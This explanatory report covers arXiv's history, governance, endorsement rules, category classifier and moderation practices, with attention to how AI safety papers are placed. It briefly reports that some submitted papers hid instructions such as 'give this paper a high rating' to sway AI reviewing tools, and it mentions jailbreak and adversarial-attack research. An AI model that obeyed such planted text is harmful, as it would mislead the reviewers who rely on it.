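# arXiv moderation, endorsement and category placement for AI safety papers

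## What arXiv is and how a paper gets onto it

arXiv (pronounced "archive") is a free online repository of scientific papers. The physicist Paul Ginsparg started it in 1991 for fellow physicists, and it now covers eight subject areas: computer science, mathematics, physics, statistics, economics, electrical engineering and systems science, and the quantitative sides of biology and of finance. Readers pay nothing and neither do authors. Most research in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind today's AI systems, appears there first, and so does much of the research on making those systems safe. The rules by which arXiv admits and sorts papers therefore affect how soon that research becomes public and which readers come across it.

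Most papers on arXiv start out as preprints, which are papers that authors make public before peer review or without it. In peer review, a journal or conference asks other specialists whether to publish a manuscript and what to change, which can take months. arXiv also takes what Physics Today (2026) calls postprints, which are papers that a refereed journal has already accepted. Many authors post a preprint, send the same manuscript to a journal, and later replace the arXiv copy with a revised version.

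### Why researchers post there first

Posting early lets researchers claim an idea, get comments on it and avoid journal paywalls, as the science journalist Jones (2026) notes in an interview with Greg Morrisett, the dean who then oversaw arXiv at Cornell University. A public, dated paper is evidence of who had a result first. The trade magazine Research Information also lists establishing priority as one of arXiv's uses.

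These reasons matter more in machine learning than in most fields. Its main outlets are conferences with fixed deadlines, and several months pass between a deadline and the meeting, long enough for another group to release the same idea. Morrisett told Jones that computer science, and certain AI subfields in particular, were the fastest-growing part of arXiv. One drawback of early posting is that some venues want reviewers not to know who wrote a paper, and a preprint with names on it can reveal this. Another is that errors spread as fast as results. Morrisett's examples were an early analysis of the covid virus's genome, which reached other scientists without waiting for referees, and a paper on room-temperature superconductivity, which was debated until other researchers posted papers explaining its flaws.

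arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). In its first year it received about ten a month. The collection passed three million articles in 2026, four years after it passed two million, and 284,000 of those articles arrived in 2025. Nearly 30 paid staff run the service, but volunteers do most of the judging of papers. In 2023 there were 205 volunteers and an average of about 17,000 submissions a month, or more than 80 per volunteer.

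### Who runs arXiv

Ginsparg brought arXiv to Cornell in 2001, and it stayed part of the university until 1 July 2026, when it became an independent nonprofit corporation, arXiv, Inc.

Money was one reason. Physics Today reported that arXiv spent about $6.7 million in the 2025 fiscal year and ran a deficit of $297,000. Cornell Tech, the university's New York City campus, had been covering such deficits, but its dean, Morrisett, said it would not have the funds to continue. He also said that some organisations, especially in Europe and Asia, would rather give to a nonprofit than to an American university. Ginsparg argued that a university exists mainly for its own students, staff and alumni, and that a worldwide exchange of papers on this scale is not central to that purpose. Boboris (2026) announced on arXiv's blog that by September the new organisation had commitments of $17.2 million over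 three to five years from Simons Foundation International, the trading firm XTX Markets and the Siegel Family Endowment. Part of the money is for technical work on handling AI-generated content.

A board of directors now sets arXiv's overall direction. According to arXiv's governance page, *Board of Directors*, the corporation has two founding members, Cornell and the Simons Foundation (a New York charity that funds science). Each appoints four directors, and the full board may add up to four more. The founding members' powers pass to the board by 31 July 2031. The chair is Ivan Oransky, an adviser to the Simons Foundation and co-founder of Retraction Watch, a publication that tracks retractions of scientific papers. Penelope Lewis became the first chief executive on 17 August 2026 and reports to the board.

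Cornell still names half of the founding board. The existing staff moved to the new organisation, and those in New York still work in Cornell Tech's offices. In October, Boboris (2026) wrote in *Scheduled Database Maintenance* that arXiv's services and database still ran on Cornell servers, and that the database was scheduled to move to the cloud on 28 October.

Decisions about individual papers, and much of the policy behind them, are made well below the board. Three advisory councils remained after the change, for institutions, science and editorial matters. *Who We Are*, arXiv's list of its governing bodies, also includes an editorial committee for each of the eight subject areas; the computer science committee is called CoRR, for Computing Research Repository. Morrisett told Jones that the communities of moderators decide the standards for acceptance. Computer scientists and mathematicians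 may therefore face different expectations.

### Categories

A category is one of arXiv's subject classes, of which there are about 150. Its short name usually joins a subject area to a specialty, so that "cs.LG" stands for machine learning within computer science. The official list, *Category Taxonomy*, describes the scope of most categories in a few lines. Five of them come up constantly in connection with AI safety:

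| Category | Name | Scope in the official list |
|---|---|---|
| cs.LG | Machine Learning | All aspects of machine learning research, including robustness, explanation and fairness; also applications of its methods |
| cs.AI | Artificial Intelligence | All areas of AI except those with their own category: vision, robotics, machine learning, multiagent systems and language |
| cs.CL | Computation and Language | Natural language processing |
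| cs.CR | Cryptography and Security | All areas of cryptography and security |
| cs.CY | Computers and Society | The impact of computers on society, computer ethics, public policy and law |

arXiv files every paper under one primary category, which appears in the margin of the paper's first page. It can also announce the paper in additional categories, called cross-lists. For example, a paper with cs.LG as its primary category and a cross-list to cs.CY goes out in arXiv's regular mailings to subscribers of both categories.

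The submitter, the account holder who uploads the paper, proposes these categories. Moderators are volunteer subject experts, normally with a doctorate, who judge whether a submission suits arXiv and where it belongs. They can reclassify a paper by changing its primary category or cross-lists, either before or after it goes public. They can also decline a submission, in which case arXiv does not post it. A submission on hold is kept back from announcement while staff or moderators look at it.

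Before submitting to a subject area, an author needs permission, which arXiv calls endorsement. arXiv endorses some people automatically and asks others to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author. One endorsement covers a group of related categories, called an endorsement domain.

### The route of a submission

A first paper passes through seven steps:

1. The submitter registers an account, with an institutional email address if there is one.
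2. If the submitter is new to the subject area, arXiv grants an endorsement automatically or asks for one from an established author.
3. The submitter picks a primary category and any cross-lists.
4. The submitter uploads the paper, ideally as source files in LaTeX (the typesetting system that most mathematicians and computer scientists use), and adds a title and abstract.
5. arXiv's software processes the files and runs automated checks for technical and other problems.
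6. Moderators consider the content and the category, and may reclassify the paper, hold it or decline it.
7. arXiv announces the paper, which gives it a permanent identifier and a place in the mailings.

The second and third steps overlap because whether a submitter needs an endorsement depends on the category. Submitters must also grant arXiv an irrevocable licence to distribute the work, according to the *Submission Guidelines*. While a paper is in the queue, they can take it back to fix a mistake, but it may then miss that day's announcement. Once the paper is public, they can only add new versions or a withdrawal notice. Earlier versions stay up, and arXiv considers removal requests only if the submitter had no legal right to grant the licence.

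A submission with no complications is announced quickly. arXiv announces papers five times a week, at 20:00 US Eastern time from Sunday to Thursday, and each announcement has a 14:00 cutoff on a weekday (*Availability of submissions*). A paper submitted just before the cutoff on a Tuesday is public six hours later. One submitted just after the cutoff on a Thursday or Friday waits a little over three days.

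arXiv assigns a paper's identifier, which begins with the year and month, only when it announces the paper. Nobody can reserve an identifier in advance or have it backdated. A paper submitted at the end of October and announced in November therefore carries a November identifier, though its date stamp shows when the authors completed the submission. The date stamp is better evidence of who had an idea first, but it helps only once the paper is public.

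Holds are the usual reason for a longer wait. Some are technical, and arXiv's help page *Why is my submission on Hold?* advises authors to check for broken references, line numbers left in the draft, and PDF text that a machine cannot read. Staff write to the author if there is a technical problem to fix. Other holds give moderators more time to review the content, and the author may hear nothing until the hold is resolved because arXiv does not send regular updates. The same page says holds usually last under 48 hours, while the *Submission Status* help page gives several days. Neither estimate is guaranteed for a particular paper. Submitting the paper again lengthens the delay.

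### What moderation is not

arXiv asks for work that is "topical and refereeable", meaning that it is on a subject arXiv covers and of a kind that a journal could send to referees. Moderators look for originality and significance and can decline a paper that lacks them, but moderation is not peer review, and they do not check proofs or repeat experiments. Morrisett told Jones, "if it looks and smells like a scientific paper, we're likely to accept it". His examples of submissions that fail this test were students' homework, the occasional cold fusion paper and supposed solutions to P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science.

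Morrisett also said that journalists often take a paper's presence on arXiv as a sign of approval. arXiv disclaims any such approval, and authors remain responsible for their papers' contents. As an example, he said arXiv had searched its papers for instructions such as "give this paper a high rating", which authors can plant to sway an AI system that a reviewer might be using. It found them in a handful of papers but left those papers up because it did not want to adjudicate.

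arXiv's staff and moderators give authors no feedback on submissions, and authors may not contact moderators directly about them. An author can appeal a decline or a reclassification, but the answer is final and also comes without feedback. This policy saves volunteers a great deal of work, but authors have to guess which part of a declined paper was at fault, and outsiders have difficulty studying the reasons behind moderation.

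arXiv can decline or reclassify a paper even if its submitter has been endorsed. An endorser vouches that a newcomer belongs to the field or that the paper fits the subject, but does not have to read the paper closely or confirm that it is correct. arXiv can also decline or reclassify a paper that a journal has already published, although publication can influence the moderators.

### Papers without a category of their own

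In this report, an AI safety paper is one whose main subject is preventing harm from advanced AI systems. The harm may come from a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend, or from people who misuse one. The work may be technical research, theory, evaluation (testing what a system can do or is inclined to do, such as whether it will deceive its users), or governance (the laws and institutions that constrain AI developers). A paper on making a language model more accurate at arithmetic would not count.

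arXiv's official list has no category for AI safety papers. The closest matches are cs.LG, whose description mentions robustness, explanation and fairness, and cs.CY, whose scope includes ethics and policy. Authors have to choose among categories that arXiv created around methods or older subjects, and a single paper can fit several. For example, a paper that tests ways to get a chatbot to ignore its safety training could fit cs.CR because it describes an attack, cs.CL because the attack consists of language, and cs.LG because the target is a trained model.

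arXiv has no category for AI safety, so none of its mailings, which are organised by category, collects AI safety papers. A reader who wants all of them has to follow several lists or search. Each paper goes to the moderators of whichever category the author picked, since no moderators are assigned to AI safety. arXiv's policy also allows moderators to decline work that does not fit the current classification, or whose intended audience is a community arXiv does not serve. An essay on the long-term risks of AI, written for readers outside academic computer science, is at greater risk of being declined on these grounds than an experiment on a language model, which is at little risk.

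## 1991 to 2004: a computer science section and an endorsement rule

In August 1991 Ginsparg, a 35-year-old physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, set up a server that distributed preprints by email to anyone who subscribed. Researchers in high-energy physics already read each other's work as preprints, but the copies had gone to a select circle of people and large laboratories. The server came shortly before the web. More than a year later Ginsparg wrote in an email to a colleague at CERN, "I know nothing of WWW, what is it?" (Symmetry, 2011).

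Ginsparg expected about 100 papers in the first year. By the summer of 1992 researchers had submitted more than 1,200, according to Nautilus' *What Counts as Science?* (2016). That is about 100 a month. arXiv's own figure for its early days, ten a month, is closer to Ginsparg's forecast than to the outcome. Other disciplines soon opened archives on the same software, and *@xxx.lanl.gov* (Ginsparg, 1994) reported over 20,000 users in more than 60 countries.

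Ginsparg sorted submissions into categories and recruited volunteer moderators to help readers find the papers they wanted. As the server became better known, it attracted papers from outside the usual research circles. Ginsparg told Nautilus that many of these were "non-science," sweeping theories that claimed to overturn Einstein or connect physics with UFOs, with hardly any mathematics or experiment. He distinguished them from bad science, which other people can test and refute.

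### The Computing Research Repository

Computer scientists had no equivalent in the mid-1990s. They put papers on personal web pages and in their departments' technical report series, where nobody could search them all at once or be sure they would stay up. In May 1997 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society and journal publisher, formed a committee to plan a common repository. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell, chaired the committee.

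*CoRR*, which Halpern wrote after the repository had run for about a year, explains how the committee's 21 members chose a design. They considered joining the Los Alamos server, which had a paid staff and software that worked well, but other repositories could not easily link to it. They also considered the Networked Computer Science Technical Reference Library (NCSTRL), a shared interface to the technical reports of more than 100 institutions. It had an open design but lacked some software that a repository needs. Building a new system would have taken time, money and expertise. The committee decided to combine the two existing systems. Authors would submit papers through the Los Alamos software, and readers could also search them through NCSTRL.

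The Computing Research Repository (CoRR), arXiv's computer science section, opened on 15 September 1998. It took over an older Los Alamos archive on computation and language, which held about 900 papers. That subject is now cs.CL, the category in which many papers on language models appear.

Computer scientists also adopted physicists' habits. Authors submitted their own papers and chose the subject area. Once a version had been up for 24 hours, it stayed available even if the author replaced it. Authors who wrote in TeX, the typesetting system on which LaTeX is built, had to upload their source files, and Halpern reported "bitter complaints" about this. A first submission could easily take over 45 minutes.

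Few people used CoRR at first. Halpern put new submissions at slightly under one a day and thought it too early to tell whether the repository would catch on. *A usage based analysis of CoRR*, a commentary on his account, called CoRR's architects "remarkably prescient" but noted that their foresight had not yet been rewarded by growth in the archive.

Halpern later moderated computer science papers, according to Computational Complexity's *Joe Halpern (1953-2026)* (2026). CoRR ran on the software of the Los Alamos server, which was seven years older, so the obituary's description of CoRR as a forerunner of arXiv is true only in the sense that CoRR predates the name "arXiv". Three members of CoRR's founding committee, Steve Minton, Stuart Shieber and Jeffrey Ullman, are still on the editorial committee listed on arXiv's *Computer Science archive* page.

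### Where the computer science categories came from

Halpern's committee considered dividing computer science according to the ACM's Computing Classification System, a hierarchy of numbered headings, revised in 1998, that aims to cover all computing research. The committee liked the system's stability and coverage but found that it matched the active areas of academic computer science poorly. It was also hard to find moderators for subject areas based on the system.

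The committee therefore used two schemes. Authors chose one of the committee's own 33 subject areas and one of roughly 100 headings from the ACM system. Each subject area had a moderator, who checked that papers belonged there but did not judge their quality or novelty. *The Computing Research Repository* (Halpern and Lagoze, 1998), a paper about CoRR that was itself posted on CoRR, has the subject area cs.DL, for digital libraries, and the ACM class H.3.7.

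The committee's subject areas became today's cs categories, and some of their official descriptions still refer to ACM class numbers. For example, arXiv describes cs.CC (computational complexity) as roughly covering ACM classes F.1, F.2.3 and F.4.3, and says which related material belongs elsewhere. Such descriptions work well for subjects the ACM had classified by 1998, but they are less helpful to an author whose subject took shape later and draws on several old headings.

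A research community that existed in 1998 could ask for its own subject area in the repository. When the launch notice, *Annoucing A Computing Research Repository*, went out to computational geometry researchers, the sender pointed out that their field had one, "just as we requested" after a business meeting. AI safety had no comparable community at the time.

Halpern expected CoRR to add, divide and perhaps delete subject areas according to demand. arXiv has also opened new sections for subjects whose papers it already held. When it launched quantitative biology in September 2003, it filled the new archive with about 2,000 relevant papers cross-listed from existing areas. A field with enough papers scattered across other categories could in principle get its own section in the same way, if someone was willing to moderate it.

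As an alternative to new categories, Halpern also hoped that others would build services on top of CoRR, including specialised collections that cross disciplinary boundaries. Such a collection could gather AI safety papers without changing arXiv's categories, though it would not affect how arXiv moderates them.

### Why arXiv introduced endorsement

Before 2004, the Los Alamos software accepted submitters with an email address at a university, government laboratory or industrial research laboratory. Everyone else had to ask for access and give a minimal argument that they were doing research. Halpern wrote that the filter existed to make it easier to reject "crackpot" physics papers. He doubted that it suited computer science, where the places people do research are harder to list. The filter caused no trouble in CoRR's first year, when few people wrote from unrecognised addresses and CoRR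 turned none of them away.

An email address is weak evidence, however, because it shows where people work or study but not whether they know the subject of their paper. Moderators and staff had to catch unsuitable papers one at a time, and their work grew with the number of submissions. arXiv began requiring endorsement on 17 January 2004, citing this growth. It wanted an automated system in which established authors vouched for new ones, at much lower cost than peer review.

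arXiv phased the rule in. Only a small fraction of submitters had to find an endorser at first, with most new submitters to follow, and people who had already been active in a topic might not need one. New author accounts, introduced in July 2003, had given administrators more flexibility and let authors maintain their past submissions. Records of authorship mattered because arXiv decides who may endorse by counting papers.

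### How endorsement works

The procedure below is the one that arXiv used for computer science up to 2025.

1. **arXiv checks whether the author qualifies automatically.** It considers the subject, earlier submissions and academic affiliation. In most cases authors from known institutions got through at this point, which is why arXiv encouraged people to register with an institutional email address. The old email test thus survived inside the new system until January 2026, when arXiv stopped accepting such an address as sufficient.
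2. **An author who does not qualify receives a code.** During the submission, arXiv emails the author a link and a six-character code of letters and numbers to pass on to an endorser.
3. **The author looks for an endorser.** arXiv recommends someone the author knows personally and who knows the subject, such as a thesis adviser. Otherwise the author can open the arXiv pages of papers cited in the manuscript and click "Which of these authors are endorsers?" at the bottom. arXiv asks authors not to email large numbers of endorsers at once or to pester the same one.
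4. **The endorser decides.** An endorser should either know the author or see the paper. arXiv tells endorsers to refuse authors who are unfamiliar with the basic facts of the field, or whose work has no connection with current research in it. They may endorse only people submitting their own work, and must keep any manuscript they receive confidential.
5. **The endorser votes.** After entering the code, the endorser can vote for or against the author. Someone who wants to stay out of it simply submits nothing.

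Negative votes count against an author seeking endorsement. An author needs at least one positive endorsement, and an earlier version of arXiv's help page added that positive votes must outnumber negative ones. Under that wording, an author with one vote each way needed another supporter, so asking a doubtful stranger could leave the author worse off than not asking.

Only the endorser and arXiv's administrators can see votes and comments, though arXiv warns that authors may sometimes guess how someone voted. An author who has asked only one person and remains unendorsed knows that this person did not vote in favour, but cannot tell whether they refused or abstained.

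Endorsement is not permanent. arXiv can revoke it if a submitter violates its policies, and can suspend a person's ability to endorse others.

### Who may endorse, and for what

An endorser must have an endorsement for the area and have written enough papers in the relevant endorsement domain. arXiv counts only papers between three months and five years old on which the person is registered as an author. A co-author who did not upload a paper must claim it before it counts. The upper age limit excludes people who have stopped submitting.

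The number of papers an endorser needs varies by subject. arXiv's general instructions give no figures, stating only that an active scientist with a few years in the field should qualify. For computer science the number appears to be three, according to applicants such as Ousley, who asked for an endorser on the forum of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Public ML Community Post*, he writes that an endorser needs at least three papers in any cs category within the past five years, at least one of them more than three months old.

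His wording differs from arXiv's on recent papers, and the difference can decide whether someone qualifies. Suppose that an author asks a researcher for an endorsement on 1 October 2025. The researcher has an endorsement for computer science and has claimed all four of her papers:

| Submitted | Category | Age on 1 October 2025 | Counts under arXiv's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2020 | cs.LG | 5 years 6 months | No, too old |
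| 10 February 2021 | cs.AI | 4 years 7 months | Yes |
| 20 May 2023 | cs.CL | 2 years 4 months | Yes |
| 5 August 2025 | cs.CR | Under 2 months | No, too recent |

Only two of her papers count, so she is one short. She can endorse from 5 November 2025, when her newest paper turns three months old. She loses that ability on 10 February 2026, when the cs.AI paper turns five years old, unless she has submitted something else in time. arXiv's own wording is a better guide than Ousley's version, under which she would already qualify on 1 October because three of her papers are less than five years old and two of those are over three months old.

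The example also assumes that papers in different cs categories count together, which depends on how arXiv defines an endorsement domain. Under arXiv's general rule, most high-level subject areas are each a single domain. Physics is a notable exception, because each of its specialties is a separate domain. The rule's examples do not include computer science, but on a plain reading all of cs is one domain, and Ousley's "any cs.* category" agrees with this.

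The emails that arXiv sends to applicants can suggest that an endorsement has a narrower scope. Østerbye (2026) forwarded one to a programmers' mailing list in February 2026. In it, arXiv told him to find a registered endorser for cs.CL and referred to his request to submit to that section. The email shows which category he picked, but not whether the endorsement would also cover others. arXiv has since changed the process for mathematics and, according to its *Math Endorsement* page, requires an endorsement for each category.

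If all of computer science is one domain, the rule suits AI safety authors fairly well. Someone endorsed for a language model paper in cs.CL could later submit a policy paper to cs.CY or a paper on attacks to cs.CR without finding another endorser. But the check would also be less precise, since a researcher whose papers are all about computer graphics could endorse someone submitting a paper on AI governance.

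### The objection from outsiders

When arXiv moved to Cornell in 2001, Physics Today's *Ginsparg Takes Electronic Preprint Archive to Cornell* (2001) quoted Peter Lepage of Cornell as saying that the server had "democratized physics". Endorsement led some people to doubt this. In a reader's letter, *New Einsteins need positive environment, independent spirit*, Dolan (2006) argued that an independent researcher whom no endorser knows is "simply locked out". He added that endorsers would be cautious because they could lose their status for supporting people whose ideas were too unfamiliar. He concluded that arXiv was no more accessible to a newcomer with new ideas than the established journals were.

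Dolan remembered the Los Alamos years as more open than they were. The email filter already treated people without an institution differently, although they could apply to the staff directly and did not need a contact among existing authors. His point about contacts is stronger, because a doctoral student could ask a supervisor for an endorsement, while someone with an equally good paper and no colleagues in the field had to persuade a stranger who gained nothing by agreeing. Before 2026, a university email address often made even the supervisor's endorsement unnecessary.

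Ginsparg answered critics of arXiv's filtering in Physics World (2009), saying that the system was biased only in the sense that it served people within the research community and not "outsiders". He noted that many professional researchers thought arXiv already contained too much "garbage", while outsiders thought it contained too little. According to arXiv's help pages, people who cannot get an endorsement are free to post their papers on their own websites or send them to peer-reviewed journals.

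These replies justify having a filter, but they do not show that this one separates researchers from non-researchers. A Cornell librarian told Physics World that arXiv rejected "a few" of some 250 submissions a day. That figure is weak evidence about Dolan's complaint because it leaves out people who never found an endorser and so never completed a submission. Journals are also too slow for someone who wants to make a result public this week.

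Ousley, for example, wrote from a company address to request endorsement for an AI safety paper on adversarial safety testing of language models and alignment in automated financial decisions. Although arXiv prefers that the endorser be someone the author already knows, he offered the abstract, draft and code to any willing stranger, and said he would review work or give feedback in return.

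## The 2010s: how moderators check, hold and reclassify papers

An endorsed author still has to get each paper past arXiv's moderators, who had far more papers to check by the end of the 2010s than at the start. By 2017 arXiv was receiving 500 to 1,000 papers a day (Ginsparg, *Preprint Déjà Vu*, 2017). Monthly submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and nearly doubled again in the next two years (Boboris, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, 2026).

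Machine learning was among the fastest-growing subjects on arXiv, and its researchers used the site differently from physicists, who had mostly posted manuscripts they were sending to journals. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University and an arXiv moderator, said in a discussion published by AIhub (2020), a website about AI research, that this was changing. Many companies and laboratories in computer science were posting work that they had apparently not submitted anywhere else. A moderator's brief look may be the only outside check those papers receive.

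The number of volunteer moderators grew more slowly than submissions. In the mid-2010s arXiv listed 135 moderators and received about 100,000 submissions a year, or roughly 62 a month per moderator. By 2020 it had 194 moderators and about 15,000 submissions a month, or 77 each, according to Sigurdsson (2020), an astronomer who is arXiv's scientific director. These averages understate the work in popular subjects. A typical category received about five new papers a day, while the largest received many dozens. To manage the load, arXiv used software to sort the papers so that moderators could spend their time on the exceptions.

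### Automated technical checks

When an author finishes uploading a paper, arXiv's software processes the files and looks for technical faults, such as missing text, missing references or author names that do not match. It also compares the text with existing arXiv papers. In 2017 this comparison detected any overlap of at least seven words, including text that authors had reused from their own work.

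About 10% of submissions in 2020 had an error that arXiv referred back to the author, not counting minor ones that authors fixed while submitting. Many of these errors were unrelated to the quality of the research. Ginsparg's examples included authors who systematically swapped first names and surnames, or who uploaded two source files, so the paper's text printed twice.

### How the classifier works

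The software also estimates which category a paper belongs in. Ginsparg, Houle and colleagues, in *Mapping Subsets of Scholarly Information*, described an early version in 2003. They trained it on the titles and abstracts of about 180,000 arXiv papers, using the categories that authors had chosen. It worked as follows:

1. **Count the words.** The program ignores word order and records how often each word appears. It drops about 300 very common words, such as "the", and reduces related words to a shared stem, so that "computes" and "computing" both become "comput".
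2. **Give rare words more weight.** It multiplies each count by log(n/DF), where n is the number of papers in the collection and DF is the number that contain the word.
3. **Adjust for length.** It rescales the resulting list of numbers, called a vector, so that a long abstract does not count for more than a short one.
4. **Score the paper for each category.** Every category has its own weight for each word. The program multiplies the paper's numbers by these weights, adds up the results and adds a constant. A score above zero means that the paper probably belongs in the category.

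In the second step, for example, a word that appears in 1,800 of 180,000 papers gets a multiplier of log(100), or about 4.6 with natural logarithms. A word found in half of the papers gets log(2), or about 0.7, so one use of the rarer word counts more than six times as much.

The program learns the category weights with a support vector machine. This method treats each paper as a point in a space with one dimension per word, and searches for the flat boundary that separates a category's papers from all others with the widest gap. It allows some papers to fall on the wrong side, at a penalty.

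The method did very well on categories with more than 10,000 papers and less well on those with fewer than 500. Small categories are difficult because a program can be highly accurate without finding any of their papers. If 1,000 of 100,000 papers belong to a category, a program that always answers "no" is 99% accurate. Ginsparg and colleagues reduced this problem by converting scores into probabilities, but in 2020 Sigurdsson still reported trouble with smaller categories.

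The team also used the classifier to find papers for the quantitative biology section before it opened. Volunteers read 5,565 physics papers from areas where biological work was common and marked 466 as mainly about biology. The team corrected some of these labels, trained the classifier on the corrected set, and ran it on 28,830 papers going back to 1992. The classifier identified 1,649 as quantitative biology. "Protein" and "DNA" counted most strongly in favour of a paper. Words such as "epidemic", which physicists used for the spread of rumours, caused errors.

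Someone could search arXiv for AI safety papers in the same way, starting with a few hundred papers that volunteers had labelled. The vocabulary would cause similar confusion, since "alignment" can mean making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend or, in machine translation, matching the words of two sentences.

By 2020 arXiv had three classifiers. Ginsparg's used the full text of a paper, a faster one used only basic information about it, and a broader package was still being tested. The system suggests a category during submission, which the author can accept, add as a cross-list or ignore.

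### How the software flags unusual papers

Ginsparg intended the classifier only to save moderators from sorting misfiled papers. He then noticed that the papers it couldn't place in any category were often fringe science. *Automating the Horae* (Reyes-Galindo, 2016), an interview study of arXiv's physics moderators, describes how arXiv came to use these classification failures in screening.

Another filter examined writing style using the very common words that the 2003 classifier had discarded, because researchers trained in a field use words like "and" or "that" in characteristic proportions. Ginsparg found that papers by people without such training stood out even when he ignored their technical terms, a result he called "The Holy Grail of Crackpot Filtering".

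The software flags these papers, and a person decides whether to decline them. But an unusual paper gets more scrutiny than a conventional one of the same quality, possibly because of its vocabulary. An AI safety paper that mixes moral philosophy with machine learning could plausibly stand out, whereas one that reports experiments on a language model resembles many other submissions.

Reyes-Galindo also describes a possible feedback loop. arXiv updates its filters partly based on moderators' decisions, and moderators see the classifier's results when they decide, so a mistaken habit could reinforce itself. The moderators he interviewed doubted that the software influenced them much, and he did not test whether it did.

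### Who the moderators are

About 100 people moderate computer science papers. Most work at universities, and a few work at companies such as Google and IBM. arXiv lists their names by subject area but not by category, so an author cannot look up who handles cs.AI or cs.LG.

Both arXiv's staff and the editorial committee for the subject area must approve a new moderator. Sigurdsson's ideal candidate already checks the new papers in a category every morning and would like to see them first. Large categories tend to have several moderators, who share the work or take turns. If a category has nobody available, a "super-moderator" responsible for several categories may fill in.

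Dietterich chairs the Computer Science Section Editorial Committee. The *Computer Science archive* page lists 14 members, six of whom, including Dietterich, also moderate papers. The committee advises on policy, and moderators pass along comments from their research communities to it. Before arXiv left Cornell, the university had the final say on policy.

Authors can ask the chair through arXiv's support portal to look at an unusual case. The chair checks for procedural errors but very rarely overrules a moderator's judgement of a paper's content.

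### What moderators see and what they can do

Moderators see each submission with the classifier's scores. If a paper scores highly for a category the author did not choose, the system may also show it to that category's moderators. Moderators base most decisions on the title and abstract. The physics moderators in Reyes-Galindo's study also looked for familiar names, current topics, standard methods and suitable references, and read very few papers in full.

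In an interview for CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), Sigurdsson said a paper by an established author usually passes unless something raises a concern, while new authors get a closer look. arXiv also warns authors to expect more scrutiny if it has delayed or declined their earlier work.

If a paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and arXiv posts it. Reyes-Galindo calls this "negative moderation". A moderator who sees a problem can leave a short comment, propose another primary category, add or remove cross-lists, put the paper on hold or decline it. In physics and mathematics, moderators can also move a paper that no specialist community seems to want into a general category. Many physicists regard "general physics" as a dumping ground. It received 302 papers between July 2014 and June 2015, out of more than 100,000 on arXiv.

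Moderators change papers' categories much more often than they reject papers. Sigurdsson wrote in 2020 that a few percent of submissions had their categories changed, often by adding a cross-list. One physics moderator told Reyes-Galindo that he had rejected three to five papers in ten years but moved papers to other categories fairly often.

arXiv's paid editorial staff do the work around these decisions. They check technical requirements, help moderators and handle all correspondence with authors, so a moderator never writes to an author directly.

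### Holds and the daily cutoff

An author's account page shows the same status, "on hold", for a technical hold, which the author may have to fix, and for an editorial hold, during which moderators consider the content or category. An author who has heard nothing after 48 hours can ask the support staff to check, according to *Why is my submission on Hold?*

Unfinished submissions expire after 14 days without changes, but those on hold do not, so an editorial hold can last for weeks. In 2020, about 0.5% of submissions were on hold for two weeks or more, or about 75 of each month's submissions. Sigurdsson blamed most of the long holds on coordination problems, such as an absent moderator, a disagreement over categories or an unsettled policy question, so a long wait is poor evidence that moderators dislike a paper.

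The daily schedule puts moderators under time pressure. In 2016, authors could submit until 16:00 Eastern time for the announcement at 20:00, so moderators had as little as four hours, according to Nautilus. The cutoff is now 14:00, which gives them at least six. If no person or program flags a paper in that time, it is announced, even if the moderators were too busy to check it. Once someone puts a paper on hold, though, it stays there until someone acts on it.

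arXiv lists each day's papers in order of arrival, and papers near the top collect a disproportionate share of citations. Authors who know this have a reason to submit just after the 14:00 cutoff.

### An interpretability paper sent to cs.AI

Suppose a researcher has written a paper on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained AI model. She has found a group of artificial neurons that become active when a language model gives a false answer. She is already endorsed for computer science and submits the paper at 11:00 on a Tuesday with cs.AI as its only category.

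The classifier suggests cs.LG because the abstract is full of words like "neurons", "layers" and "training". She ignores the suggestion because she considers her work AI safety and expects people interested in that to read cs.AI. The files pass the technical checks, and her account page shows the paper in the queue for that evening.

A cs.AI moderator reads the abstract. The official description of cs.AI excludes machine learning, which has its own category, and the classifier gives the paper a high score for cs.LG, so the moderator proposes cs.LG as the primary category. The moderator also puts the paper on hold until a cs.LG moderator has seen it, and the researcher sees only that the status has changed.

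On Thursday morning a cs.LG moderator accepts the paper and keeps cs.AI as a cross-list, though nobody has checked its claims about what the neurons do. arXiv announces the paper in both categories' mailings at 20:00 that day, two days later than its author expected.

The result would be worse if the cs.LG moderator also turned the paper away. Sigurdsson calls a submission an "orphan" when moderators for every proposed primary category have refused it, and arXiv may decline it as out of scope. This could happen even if each moderator thinks the paper is competent but better suited to another category.

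### Grounds for declining a paper

arXiv keeps the right to decline any submission and does not publish a complete list of reasons. These are the main ones it gives:

| Ground | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Little original research | Course projects, research proposals, news and political material |
| Limited scholarly interest | Work without enough novelty or significance for the field |
| Poor preparation | Careless figures, sections or references; unprofessional language; work needing major revision |
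| Dishonesty | Falsified or plagiarised content; a false affiliation |
| Scope | A subject or community that arXiv does not serve |
| Rights | Material the submitter has no legal right to distribute |

Authors who post several similar papers may also have to combine them. Some grounds leave moderators considerable room for judgement. Dietterich's own test in 2020 was whether a paper made a scientific claim, offered some evidence for it and cited other work. Class projects, badly done reviews and many papers that claimed to detect COVID-19 from chest x-rays failed this test. Some of the x-ray papers gave accuracy to four significant figures after testing on 100 images, without any estimate of uncertainty. With 100 images, accuracy can change only in steps of one percentage point, and a score of 95% would be compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 89% to 98%.

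He also described "flag-planting", or posting an unfinished paper to claim an idea before competitors do. Around 2018, all the big laboratories had posted papers on automatic image captions within a week of each other. When a paper looked unfinished, moderators asked the authors to complete it before resubmitting.

Dietterich did not want moderation to slow the field down. He gave the example of a set of papers submitted to a machine learning conference. They proposed defences against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that make a computer vision system misread it. A group that included Berkeley researchers broke most of the defences before the conference took place. In security research like this, a few months' delay would have left people relying on defences that did not work.

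### How appeals work

An author who disagrees with a decision can appeal through the support portal. According to *Appealing a moderation decision*, the appeal must explain what the research is about and why it fits the requested category. If arXiv declined the paper, the author must include a copy. Colleagues cannot appeal on the author's behalf to get a declined paper accepted.

Staff send each appeal to an appellate moderator, who considers the paper, the original decision and the correspondence. Most appeals take up to two weeks. Staff then report the outcome, sometimes with changes the author must make. A refusal is final and comes without detailed feedback.

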